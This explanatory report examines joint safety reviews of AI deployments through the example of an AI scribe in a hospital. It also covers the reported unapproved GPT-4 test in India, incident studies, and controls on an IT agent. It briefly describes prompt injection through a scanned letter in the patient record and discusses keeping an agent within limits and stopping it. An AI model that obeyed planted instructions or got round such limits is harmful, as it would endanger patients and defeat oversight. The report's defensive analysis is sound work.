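Some of the missing files belong to old software. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems which have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Long use does expose faults that staff notice, but Oskrochi and colleagues point to others that staff missed. For example, an error in one version of QRISK2, which calculates the risk of heart disease, affected at least 260,000 people over seven years before anyone found or acted on it. A scribe's omissions would be similarly hard to notice, because each note looks normal.

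Most of these gaps are duties that had an owner who did not perform them, or at least kept no evidence of doing so. One free-text reply, however, describes a buyer and its suppliers each leaving the task to the other. The organisation did not ask for the supplier's safety documents when it bought software, because "suppliers should provide this by default", and it did not record whether they had. A supplier could just as reasonably expect customers who wanted the documents to ask for them, and the misunderstanding could last for years. Another organisation did ask, received nothing, and used the product anyway, intending to assess it at the next upgrade. It knew about the gap and accepted it, so a reminder to communicate better would not have helped.

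### Why the work was not done

The same researchers returned to the replies in *Unfit for the future?* (2026), to look for the causes. BMJ Group, whose journal published the analysis in August, lists four:

- People did not understand the standards well.
- Organisations lacked basic structures for oversight, such as a register of the systems in use.
- The processes for checking products did not work.
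- Organisations treated the role of clinical safety officer as an addition to somebody's existing job.

The researchers argue that these causes reinforce one another. They can't show how much each contributes, since they worked from short written answers to an information request and could not ask follow-up questions. (Their totals also differ slightly from those in the original study, with 211 replies instead of 204 and 14,848 products instead of 14,747.)

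Trusts reported an average of 1.3 full-time-equivalent clinical safety officers, and planning boards reported 0.4. In the original study, provider trusts used an average of 107 products, so each full-time officer would have about 82 to look after. With 220 working days a year, that leaves less than three days a year per product to write the safety case, keep it up to date and look into incidents. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different sets of replies. The real time per product is probably lower, because the comments suggested that officers had less time than their organisations reported. Eleven organisations had made the work part of a senior leader's job, such as the chief nurse's.

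Naming a senior person as responsible for a duty looks like taking safety seriously, and that person can get decisions made. The researchers point out that senior leaders also have the least time to do the work. For the scribe, the hospital's medical director might be the right person to be accountable for checking draft notes, but someone else would have to compare them with the recordings every month.

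The shortage may get worse. In Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*, Ben Jeeves, who chairs the safety officers' council, called the original findings "alarming but not surprising" and said that the gap would remain unless the number of officers grew with the number of products. A joint safety review can add to the problem, because every safeguard that the group assigns to "the hospital" takes time from the same few people. The facilitator should therefore ask how many hours each duty will take and who will work them.

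### Microsoft, OpenAI and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a standing review for AI models. OpenAI develops the models and Microsoft builds products on them, so the two firms stand in roughly the same relation as the scribe's developer and vendor. Microsoft (2023) described their joint Deployment Safety Board in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The process dates from 2021 and works as follows:

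1. The two firms agree on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a review.
2. When a model reaches a threshold, the board must review it before its first release or its use in a further product.
3. Teams prepare a detailed record of how the firms identified, measured and managed the risks, including the results of adversarial tests and, where appropriate, outside evaluations.
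4. The board examines this record and what the model can do.
5. Microsoft then reviews the finished product separately, since a product can have safeguards that the model lacks.

Microsoft said the board had reviewed several models in this way, including GPT-4. In describing the process, it didn't specify the thresholds or what happens if one firm goes ahead without the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had begun quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. He said that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that he had been told Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft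 from releasing it more widely.

Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it.

Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on Bing in India without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in the New Yorker in April 2026, drawing on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises their findings on India. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, heard about the test informally after a meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, said the incident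 had been "kind of completely ignored". After the investigation appeared, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, gives a similar account in a book about OpenAI. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had run the test without approval. He also told them that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

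Microsoft's reversal leaves little doubt that the test used GPT-4. The claim that the test lacked clearance rests on the journalists' sources and documents, because the confirmation reported by Madhyamam concerns only the model. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him. It is also somewhat unclear which body should have approved the test in 2022, because Shaw mentions a "predecessor" and Microsoft dates the review process, but not necessarily the board in its later form, to 2021.

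If the accounts are right, the review failed even though the firms had assigned the duty and people knew about it. Microsoft could run the test without waiting for an answer, so in practice the board could only advise. The definition of a release also matters. The people typing questions into Bing were ordinary users, even if an engineer might think of a trial in one country as a way to collect evidence for the review. The scribe's vendor could similarly argue that a pilot in one clinic comes before the release, so the interface agreement should say that any use with real patients counts as a release.

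Microsoft's statement from October 2023 is evidence that the board existed at that time. Microsoft also said it expected the process to change, so the description is a poor guide to how the two firms review models now.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

Four remedies, each best suited to a particular failure, recur in these cases: a named owner, evidence of completion, the power to stop a release, and outside enforcement.

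| Failure | Remedy that addresses it most directly | What the scribe's group could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had the duty | A named owner for every serious hazard | Keep the review open until somebody owns "the note omits an allergy" |
| The owner did not perform the duty | Evidence of completion, with outside enforcement if the owner still does nothing | Have the vendor send its test results before each change of model |
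| Somebody bypassed the review | Power to stop a release | Keep every clinic on the old model until the hospital's safety officer approves the new one |
| Each party thought the other had acted | A named owner, and evidence that goes to the other party | Set a date for the results, and treat silence as a failed test |

**A named owner.** BP's unused 2008 matrix would have required a firm's name beside each safeguard against a blowout. An empty box in a matrix is easier to notice than a subject missing from a five-page document. But the matrix has to start from a list of hazards, or it will cover only the subjects people remembered. The English figures also show that naming an owner achieves little if that person has no time for the work. The group should record the owner's name, the hours set aside for the work, and a deputy.

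Evidence that a duty was completed helps only if it concerns the right hazard. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, senior visitors from BP and Transocean were aboard to celebrate seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. The record was real, but it provided almost no information about the condition of the well. A hospital would make the same mistake if it relied on the share of notes approved instead of comparing a sample of notes with the recordings.

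The evidence also has to go to someone who will notice if it doesn't arrive. BP discussed the incident of 8 March with Transocean, but only verbally and informally, and the Chemical Safety Board found signs that Transocean had not made changes as a result. Neither firm had a written action whose completion it could check later. The scribe's vendor should send the hospital its test results every month, even when they show no problems. Otherwise the hospital can't tell whether the tests found nothing wrong or nobody ran them.

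The power to stop a release can't lie with the facilitator, who doesn't decide whether the hospital accepts a risk, or with the person whose deadline depends on the release. It is stronger as a technical control than as a contract clause. If the vendor's software cannot send a clinic's recordings to a new model until the hospital's safety officer approves that model, the vendor can bypass her only deliberately. If there is only a clause, an engineer in a hurry may break it without knowing.

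A power to stop changes can delay improvements, which is why the emergency exception described earlier is necessary. Those who hold the power may also decline to use it. By Kokotajlo's account, the Deployment Safety Board knew about the Indian test and let the wider release go ahead. Keeping the old model in place until the safety officer responds, the default suggested earlier, makes this less likely, because she can prevent a change without confronting anyone and the vendor has to bring her evidence.

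**Outside enforcement.** A firm may need pressure from someone other than its business partner to carry out an expensive duty. A hospital that depends on its AI scribe every day, for example, may be reluctant to threaten the vendor. In England, no central body monitors whether organisations follow the safety standards. The 2026 analysis recommends that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care providers, take this on. Transocean's explanation supports this recommendation. The company said it had not applied its more rigorous risk assessments at Macondo because American regulations did not require them.

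But regulators can overlook the same hazards as the firms. When the Macondo well blew out, BP was a finalist for a safety award from the American offshore regulator, which judged candidates mainly on personal safety. Inspectors who only counted safety files in English hospitals would probably get more files, including more of the copied ones that Oskrochi and colleagues describe. To judge the work behind them, an inspector would have to pick one hazard, such as the omitted allergy, and ask to see what each party had done about it.

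An enforcement scheme also has to cover every firm with a duty. The main American safety rule that followed Macondo does not apply directly to drilling contractors or clarify how they and the operators should divide responsibility for major hazards, though the regulator has said it can cite contractors under other rules. Similarly, if the English standards do not cover the scribe's developer, inspectors could hold the hospital and the vendor to their duties, but the developer's duty to give notice of a new model would depend entirely on its contract with the vendor.

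For a change of model, the group could combine the remedies in one entry of the hazard log:

- **Duty:** test the new model on 50 transcripts in which a question about allergies has no recorded answer.
- **Owner:** a named test engineer at the vendor, with a deputy and two days set aside for each change.
- **Evidence:** the results reach the hospital's safety officer five working days before the change. If they do not arrive, the test counts as failed.
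- **Power to stop:** no clinic moves to the new model, even for a trial, until the officer approves it in the vendor's system.
- **Enforcement:** the hospital may withhold part of its fee if the vendor skips the test, and it keeps the results for inspectors.

The entry should also cover what happens if the developer withdraws the old model before the officer has approved the new one. Unless the firms have agreed on another arrangement, the doctors will have to type their notes until she approves it. If the hospital isn't prepared for that, she has the formal power to stop the change but can't use it in practice.

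## Whether these methods suit AI deployments

HAZOP, FMEA and STPA developed around plants, cars and aircraft, where engineers can diagram the system and somebody usually has to approve a change before it happens. An AI product may run on a model that another firm replaces at short notice, and it may have thousands of customers. Analysts have applied some of these methods to AI systems, but trials inside one organisation can't show whether a supplier and a customer can apply them together.

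### Hazard analyses of AI systems

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) considers FMEA and STPA as tools for machine-learning practitioners. It argues that because a machine-learning system depends on its surroundings and on society at large, its makers need methods that cover more than the software. The paper also notes that accidents fell after aerospace and medical-device firms took up safety engineering. That is a good reason to try the methods on AI, but those industries also had regulators and accident investigators, so the fall doesn't show how much the analyses contributed.

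Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied all four steps of STPA to an AI agent that does research inside the company that developed it. The analysis starts from 18 hazards and has at least 24 control actions. Four questions about each action give at least 96 entries, and Mylius took four of them through to the last step as a demonstration. Mylius found causes that an earlier published safety argument for the same system had left out, but acknowledges that the earlier argument was only a sketch. The comparison therefore doesn't show that STPA is better than other systematic methods.

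On staff time, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of an online service. They reported defects and estimated that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If "part-time" means half their hours, the pilot took about 92 person-days, compared with 24 for a three-day review with eight people. The pilot did not concern an AI product, and the estimate of preventable incidents is Google's own.

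*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) combines STPA with two related methods. STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) checks a written plan for missing controllers, duties and feedback. FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) traces how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard without any single failure. The researchers had no access to a real company, so they modelled a generic AI developer using published safety frameworks, laws and other public material. In a first pass with STECA, they found about 50 points on which the public record was incomplete or inconsistent. In a second pass, they looked for evidence on each requirement, marked it "evidenced", "violated" or "unknown", and turned every "unknown" into a request for disclosure.

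In both analyses the developer is also the deployer, and the analysts worked from documents. Nobody had to persuade a second firm to reveal a weakness or accept a duty. The MHRA's 2026 workshop was closer to a joint review, but it assigned no duties and its list of participants included no model developer.

A hospital that asks its suppliers for an existing hazard analysis may not get one. In September 2025, Mylius found that the leading AI developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but did not describe a systematic method for identifying hazards.

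### How often harm involves more than one firm

Joint reviews would be a poor use of time if most AI harm involved systems developed and deployed by the same company. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) come closest to counting such cases in *From Incidents to Insights*. They analysed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of the incidents, and neither the developer nor the deployer was known in another 9.4%.

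The remaining cases, about 46%, may not all involve two firms, because some have only one known party. The figure also doesn't account for components, since a company that deploys its own product may have bought the part that failed. And the database depends on the press, which reports surprising events. At least 41 of the entries are Tesla crashes, while a single missing allergy in a patient's record would rarely make the news.

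In one case, an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors at a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. That may have been true, but it leaves open who should have tested the model after the tailoring, which an interface agreement could have specified in one line. Richards and colleagues found no official responses in the database for cases where businesses had deployed another company's language model.

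A much larger collection doesn't give the share either. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them to companies' filings with the American securities regulator, to see whether companies had warned investors about each type of risk. As a check, they also counted suppliers of components, such as the general-purpose model inside another firm's product, which added 53 incidents. These are only the incidents that entered the sample because of a supplier's filings, so 53 out of 1,901, or about 3%, isn't the share of cases in which suppliers matter. OpenAI, for example, doesn't file with the regulator, so the models it supplies to other firms don't count towards the 53. The study's coding scheme records the deployer, the provider and the component's supplier separately, so somebody could use it to calculate the missing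 share.

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied firms that, like the scribe vendor, build products on models that others have trained. They interviewed 18 practitioners, surveyed 86 and classified 874 incidents from the same database as Richards and colleagues. Eight interviewees relied on the model's supplier to follow safe practices. Irresponsible or unintended use, including over-reliance on the output, occurred in 30.9% of the incidents, yet survey respondents rated it the least important of eight concerns (though still 4.21 out of 5). Collecting users' feedback about safety was their least common practice, and 12.8% never did it.

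These figures aren't a count of harms between firms, since a company can misuse its own product. Also, most of the interviewees had answered an email to users of one model-sharing site, and the survey respondents came from an online panel. Still, the results suggest that deployers are usually the first to see over-reliance, and that the people who could redesign the product often don't ask them about it.

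A hospital could make its own estimate with less work than any of these studies took. It could review the last 50 serious corrections to draft notes and record which firms held the information needed to prevent each error. If the vendor alone held that information in nearly every case, the hospital needs a better vendor more than it needs a joint review.

### Five premises

The argument for using joint safety reviews on AI deployments has five premises:

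1. The parties can state what the system should do.
2. They can search for departures from that intent and find hazards worth acting on.
3. They can share enough information to judge those hazards.
4. The system stays stable enough between reviews for the results to hold.
5. The supplier has few enough customers to review with each of them.

Every one of them fails for some AI products, though the failure often calls for a different kind of review rather than none.

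### Stating the intent

Carlucci and colleagues set HAZOP aside partly because it assumes well-defined nodes with a clear design intent. A language model fits that description badly. Its developer may sell the same model for writing poems, computer code and clinical notes, and nobody could define a correct output for all three in a single sentence.

But a hospital doesn't deploy a bare model. It deploys a scribe, whose purpose is much narrower. The group can leave open what counts as "clinically relevant" and add statements that anyone can check against a recording:

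- Every medicine in the draft came up in the consultation.
- If the doctor asked about allergies, the draft gives the answer or marks the gap.
- The draft contains no diagnosis that the doctor didn't state.

This is only part of the intent, but it covers some of the errors most likely to hurt a patient.

For an assistant that "helps with office work", even a partial list of correct outputs would be arbitrary. The parties can instead set constraints on what it does. In STPA, as Mylius describes it, analysts get a constraint by inverting a hazard. If the hazard is that a meeting summary reports a decision nobody made, the constraint is that a summary must not do so. A group can agree on ten such constraints without agreeing on what a good summary looks like.

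Any statement of intent also needs a date and an owner, because a system's purpose can change. Delegates at the MHRA's workshop noted that this happens when AI scribes start to support diagnosis.

### Searching for deviations

Guide words are harder to apply to a written draft than to the flow in a pipe, which can be too high or too low. A draft can go wrong in more ways than any team could list, and the same recording may produce a good draft one day and a bad one the next. The guide word "other than" is too broad to help a team find particular errors, because it would cover almost all of them.

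The group can keep the search manageable by organising it around how people use the output. Suppose later staff act on ten fields of the note, such as allergies, medicines and doses. Applying five guide words (no, part of, as well as, reverse and other than) to each field gives 50 prompts, which take two and a half hours at three minutes each. The group has to decide which wrong fields could harm someone and how, but doesn't have to predict the wording of the error.

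This shows the group what could go wrong but not how often, and nobody can work out the frequency from a language model's design. The vendor has to measure it, for example by running each of 50 test recordings ten times and counting the drafts with a missing or reversed answer. The vendor's testers can use the worksheet to choose which errors to count, since they might otherwise measure the overall share of wrong words again. The counts then help the group avoid spending an afternoon on an error that occurs once in a million notes.

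Guide words are least useful for anticipating deliberate attacks. For example, if the scribe draws on the existing record, a scanned letter in that record could contain text that the model treats as an instruction. An engineer and a clinician looking for accidental departures may never think of this. Carlucci and colleagues give HAZOP's lack of attention to adversaries as another reason for not choosing it. The group should bring in a red-teamer for any node where outside text enters.

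A second group would also produce a different list, as the repeatability studies found in hospitals. Carlucci and colleagues expect the same of STPA and related methods on AI, and claim only that these methods record each judgement so that others can dispute it. That record is useful in a joint review because, when the vendor objects to a duty, the hospital can show which judgement led to it.

### Sharing enough information

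*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes how developers, providers and deployers each monitor a system using the operational data available to them. Their data can come from distant parts of the system. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a hiring tool that relies on a prediction of candidates' quality, which relies on a text-extraction tool, which relies on software that reads scanned pages. If that software misreads a line of a CV, the recruiter may see only a low score.

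*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins and Klyman, 2025) argues that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that would make such a failure easier to isolate and correct. This is also true of the scribe. When a doctor notices that an allergy is missing from a note, the error could have come from the microphone, the speech recognition or the language model, and nobody can tell which if the vendor deleted the transcript after drafting the note.

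Better documents would help. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, poor documentation was one of the two challenges that respondents agreed with most (4.26 out of 5). Adding more documents may not help, though. One interviewee described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures, and a developer could add a page of warnings without telling the vendor anything about transcripts with gaps.

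To decide how much information the parties need, the group can ask which facts would change the safeguard in each row of the worksheet. In the penicillin case, those facts are how often the software drops short replies, whether the model marks the gap, and how long doctors spend on a draft. None of these requires the developer to reveal its training data, though the vendor may find the first embarrassing, and the hospital the third. The group could sort its statements as Carlucci and colleagues did and send each "unknown" to the firm best placed to answer it.

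If a firm refuses, the others can often measure the present system themselves, but nobody outside the developer can determine when the next model will arrive or how it will differ. The premise about information therefore holds fairly well for the present system but much less well for the next one.

### Changes that call for a new review

Allmendinger and colleagues point out that a provider can change an AI system without notifying the deployer. A worksheet completed in March could therefore be out of date by June. *AI Supply Chains* adds that a few companies at the top of the chain may gain enough market power to act unilaterally, which would affect every firm below them.

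This would be fatal if a review needed a frozen system. It needs something less, which is that the parties learn of each change and can tell which rows it affects. They could agree on triggers like these:

| What changes | Trigger | Who reports it | What the parties repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer replaces or retrains it, or the vendor switches to another | Developer to vendor, vendor to hospital | The test recordings, and every row that relies on the model's behaviour |
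| The prompt | An edit to the instructions or template adds, removes or redefines part of the output | Whoever makes the edit | The rows for the affected fields |
| A tool permission | The system gains the power to read, write, send or order something new | The firm that grants the permission | A full session on the new power, before anyone switches it on |
| The user group | A new profession, specialty, language or group of patients starts to use the system | Hospital | The assumptions of use, in a session with the new users |

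The user-group trigger is easy to neglect because the software stays the same. Suppose the hospital opens the scribe to its physiotherapists, many of whose appointments don't cover allergies. If the vendor built the warning to appear whenever the recording contains no answer, "allergies: no answer recorded" would appear in note after note, and the physiotherapists would stop noticing it, even though the same warning had worked for doctors.

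A new tool permission can be the easiest change to make and the most harmful. An engineer may need to edit only one line in a settings file to let the scribe send prescriptions to the pharmacy, but an error in a draft can then reach a patient before a second clinician has read the note. The group should treat the changed scribe as a new system, even if the vendor sells it as an update.

The parties also need a threshold below which a change doesn't trigger a review, or they will spend too much time in reviews. Correcting a spelling mistake in the template, for example, shouldn't trigger one. The vendor can log small edits, and the group can check every six months whether they have added up to a larger change.

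Triggers don't catch gradual changes in people's behavior. Doctors might spend five minutes on a draft in January and, after hundreds of good ones, only two by September, without anything happening that anybody would report. FRAM is the method best suited to this kind of change, and the group can borrow its idea without running a full analysis. The hospital could track the median time between opening a draft and approving it, and call a session if it falls below an agreed number of minutes. This is a crude measure, since a doctor may leave a draft open without reading it, but a median of twenty seconds would be strong evidence that reviews were too brief.

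### Reviewing with thousands of customers

A plant has one operator. Suppose instead that a vendor has 2,000 deployers, and a full joint review takes eight people three days. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Reviewing with each deployer would cost:

2,000 deployers × 3 days × 8 people = 48,000 person-days

At 220 working days a year, that is about 218 years of work for one person. The work would be divided very unevenly. If five of the eight people come from the hospital, each hospital spends 15 person-days, which is a lot but possible. The vendor and the developer supply the other three people, and across all the hospitals that adds up to 18,000 person-days. Together they would need about 82 people working full time for a year, after which the developer would replace the model.

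The vendor could instead hold one thorough general review with a few hospitals of different kinds. It would then hold a short local session with each deployer, and a full review only where that session shows a need.

| Part of the work | Calculation | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| One general review | 10 days × 12 people | 120 |
| Short local reviews | 2,000 deployers × ½ day × 4 people | 4,000 |
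| Full reviews for one deployer in twenty | 100 deployers × 3 days × 8 people | 2,400 |
| **Total** | | **6,520** |

This is less than a seventh of 48,000. The saving depends on how much of the analysis carries over from one customer to the next. Mylius expects many parts of an STPA to be reusable across deployments or easy to adapt, which seems right for the scribe. The scribe can drop an "mm-hm" at any hospital, and the general review can turn that problem into a duty for the vendor and an assumption of use. Hospitals differ, though, in whether their doctors have time to read what the scribe writes.

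This arrangement could go wrong in the local session. Tired staff with half a day and a printed list will tick boxes and won't add hazards that are missing from it. The vendor's representative should therefore ask the clinicians about the last draft they had to correct before anyone looks at the list. The four people then go through the assumptions of use. A deployer would move to a full review if it can't meet one of these assumptions, has rewritten the template, or has connected the scribe to another system. Any new hazard goes into the general log so that other deployers can use it in later reviews.

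The general review also needs at least one clinic that is short of staff and one that often works through interpreters. If the vendor invites its six most enthusiastic customers, it will get large teaching hospitals with good microphones.

A small supplier doesn't need any of this. One with five customers could hold a full review with all of them in 120 person-days, as much work as the general review alone.

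### Letting AI draft the analysis

These methods mostly take up people's time, and a language model might be able to do some of the work. Mylius argues that a systematic method makes this more practical because it breaks the analysis into small, well-defined tasks whose results people can trace. Mylius also cites Graydon and Lehman (2025), who advise treating safety arguments written with language models as experimental until research has validated them.

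*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lists what can go wrong when a language model drafts an STPA without controls. The model may cite a safety standard that doesn't apply or doesn't exist, or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". There may also be no second opinion, and no record of which prompt and model version produced an entry.

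To counter these errors, the researchers built a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The language model has to fill each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. Eight automatic checks look for faults such as vague wording and unverified standards. If a draft fails, the tool exports it as a finished report only if an engineer writes down a reason for overriding the checks. On 20 prompts meant to provoke mistakes, the tool's detailed rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no significant difference.

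The researchers tested their own tool, and the score measures how carefully it behaves, not whether the hazards are real. Across models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Some of that spread must come from the systems, but a group with a list of 45 couldn't tell from its length whether it was complete. Comparing two models' drafts is also hard. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names.

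The blank entries would be the most useful part for the scribe's group, because people get bored and skip combinations that software would include. But the tool can create entries only for controllers in the description it receives. If the description leaves out the receptionist who sets the length of appointments, the analysis will be incomplete even when every entry is filled in.

Checking the draft also takes time. The control structure described earlier could give up to 208 scenarios. A language model might write them in minutes, but people would need almost seven hours to read them at two minutes each. Like the clinician, they would also find it hard to spot omissions in a fluent draft. The group would do better to make its own list first and then use the model's draft to look for gaps, as a facilitator should with a worksheet from another hospital.

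In a joint review, the group also shouldn't estimate the number of undiscovered hazards from the overlap between two AI-written lists, because models trained on much the same text are unlikely to be independent. It should check whether the drafting tool uses the same model as the scribe. If so, any blind spot in the scribe may reappear in the analysis.

### A scribe, an office assistant and an agent

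Suppose the hospital that uses the scribe also buys two other AI products. Its administrators get an assistant that summarises meetings and drafts routine letters. Its IT department gets an agent, which can restart servers and change staff members' access to the hospital's systems. The premises hold to different degrees:

| | Scribe | Office assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intent** | Clear for the fields that others act on | Clear only as a list of limits | Clear for each permitted action, less so for a broad goal such as "keep the systems running" |
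| **Search** | Guide words applied to each field | A short discussion of forbidden uses | The four STPA questions for each command |
| **Information needed** | Error rates, treatment of gaps, reading times | The supplier's terms and published tests | Permissions, logs, behaviour after a refused or failed command |
| **Most important trigger** | A new model | A new use | A new tool permission |
| **Number of customers** | General review and local sessions are feasible | Usually far too many for sessions with each | Sessions with each, because every hospital's systems differ |
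| **Suitable review** | General review, then half a day locally | One page of limits, written by the hospital alone | Full joint review before connection |

The scribe suits a joint review fairly well because a mistake can kill a patient, neither firm can see everything that leads to one, and the product does roughly the same job everywhere. The weak point is notice of new models, which the hospital should settle in its contract before it spends anything on a facilitator.

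A full joint review of the office assistant would be wasted effort, because an administrator can rewrite a letter that has the wrong tone. The supplier may also have a million customers and be unwilling to meet this one. But the hospital does need somebody to notice when a low-stakes tool acquires a high-stakes use. Gao and colleagues mention a typical case of over-reliance, in which an organisation automates layoffs without human oversight. The hospital could drift towards this with an assistant that summarises staff appraisals. Managers might use the summaries for convenience at first, then come to read nothing else before deciding whose job to cut. The page of limits should explicitly prohibit that use, and anyone who wants to change it should have to ask.

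The agent needs the most thorough review of the three. With the scribe, a clinician at least stands between the draft and the record. The agent's commands take effect at once. The group can apply STPA's questions to a single one, "restart the server that holds patients' records":

- The agent doesn't restart a frozen server, and clinicians can't open any records.
- It restarts a healthy server in the middle of a clinic.
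- It restarts the server before a backup has finished.
- It keeps restarting the server because the fault lies elsewhere.

The hospital knows the clinic hours and the backup schedule. The vendor knows whether the agent can read either, and what it does after a failed attempt. The developer may know how reliably the model keeps to a limit written in plain language, such as "never during clinic hours". If the developer can't give a figure, the vendor should enforce the limit in software the model can't change.

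Asking an engineer to approve every command has the same flaw as the clinician's check. It is safer to let the agent restart test machines freely, require approval only for the few servers that can stop a clinic, and give it no access to any other machines.

The group also has to decide how people will stop the agent. One named person on each shift needs the authority to withdraw its access, and the vendor has to find out whether doing so also cancels queued commands. The group should test the procedure at night on a copy of the hospital's systems, with the engineer who would be on duty.
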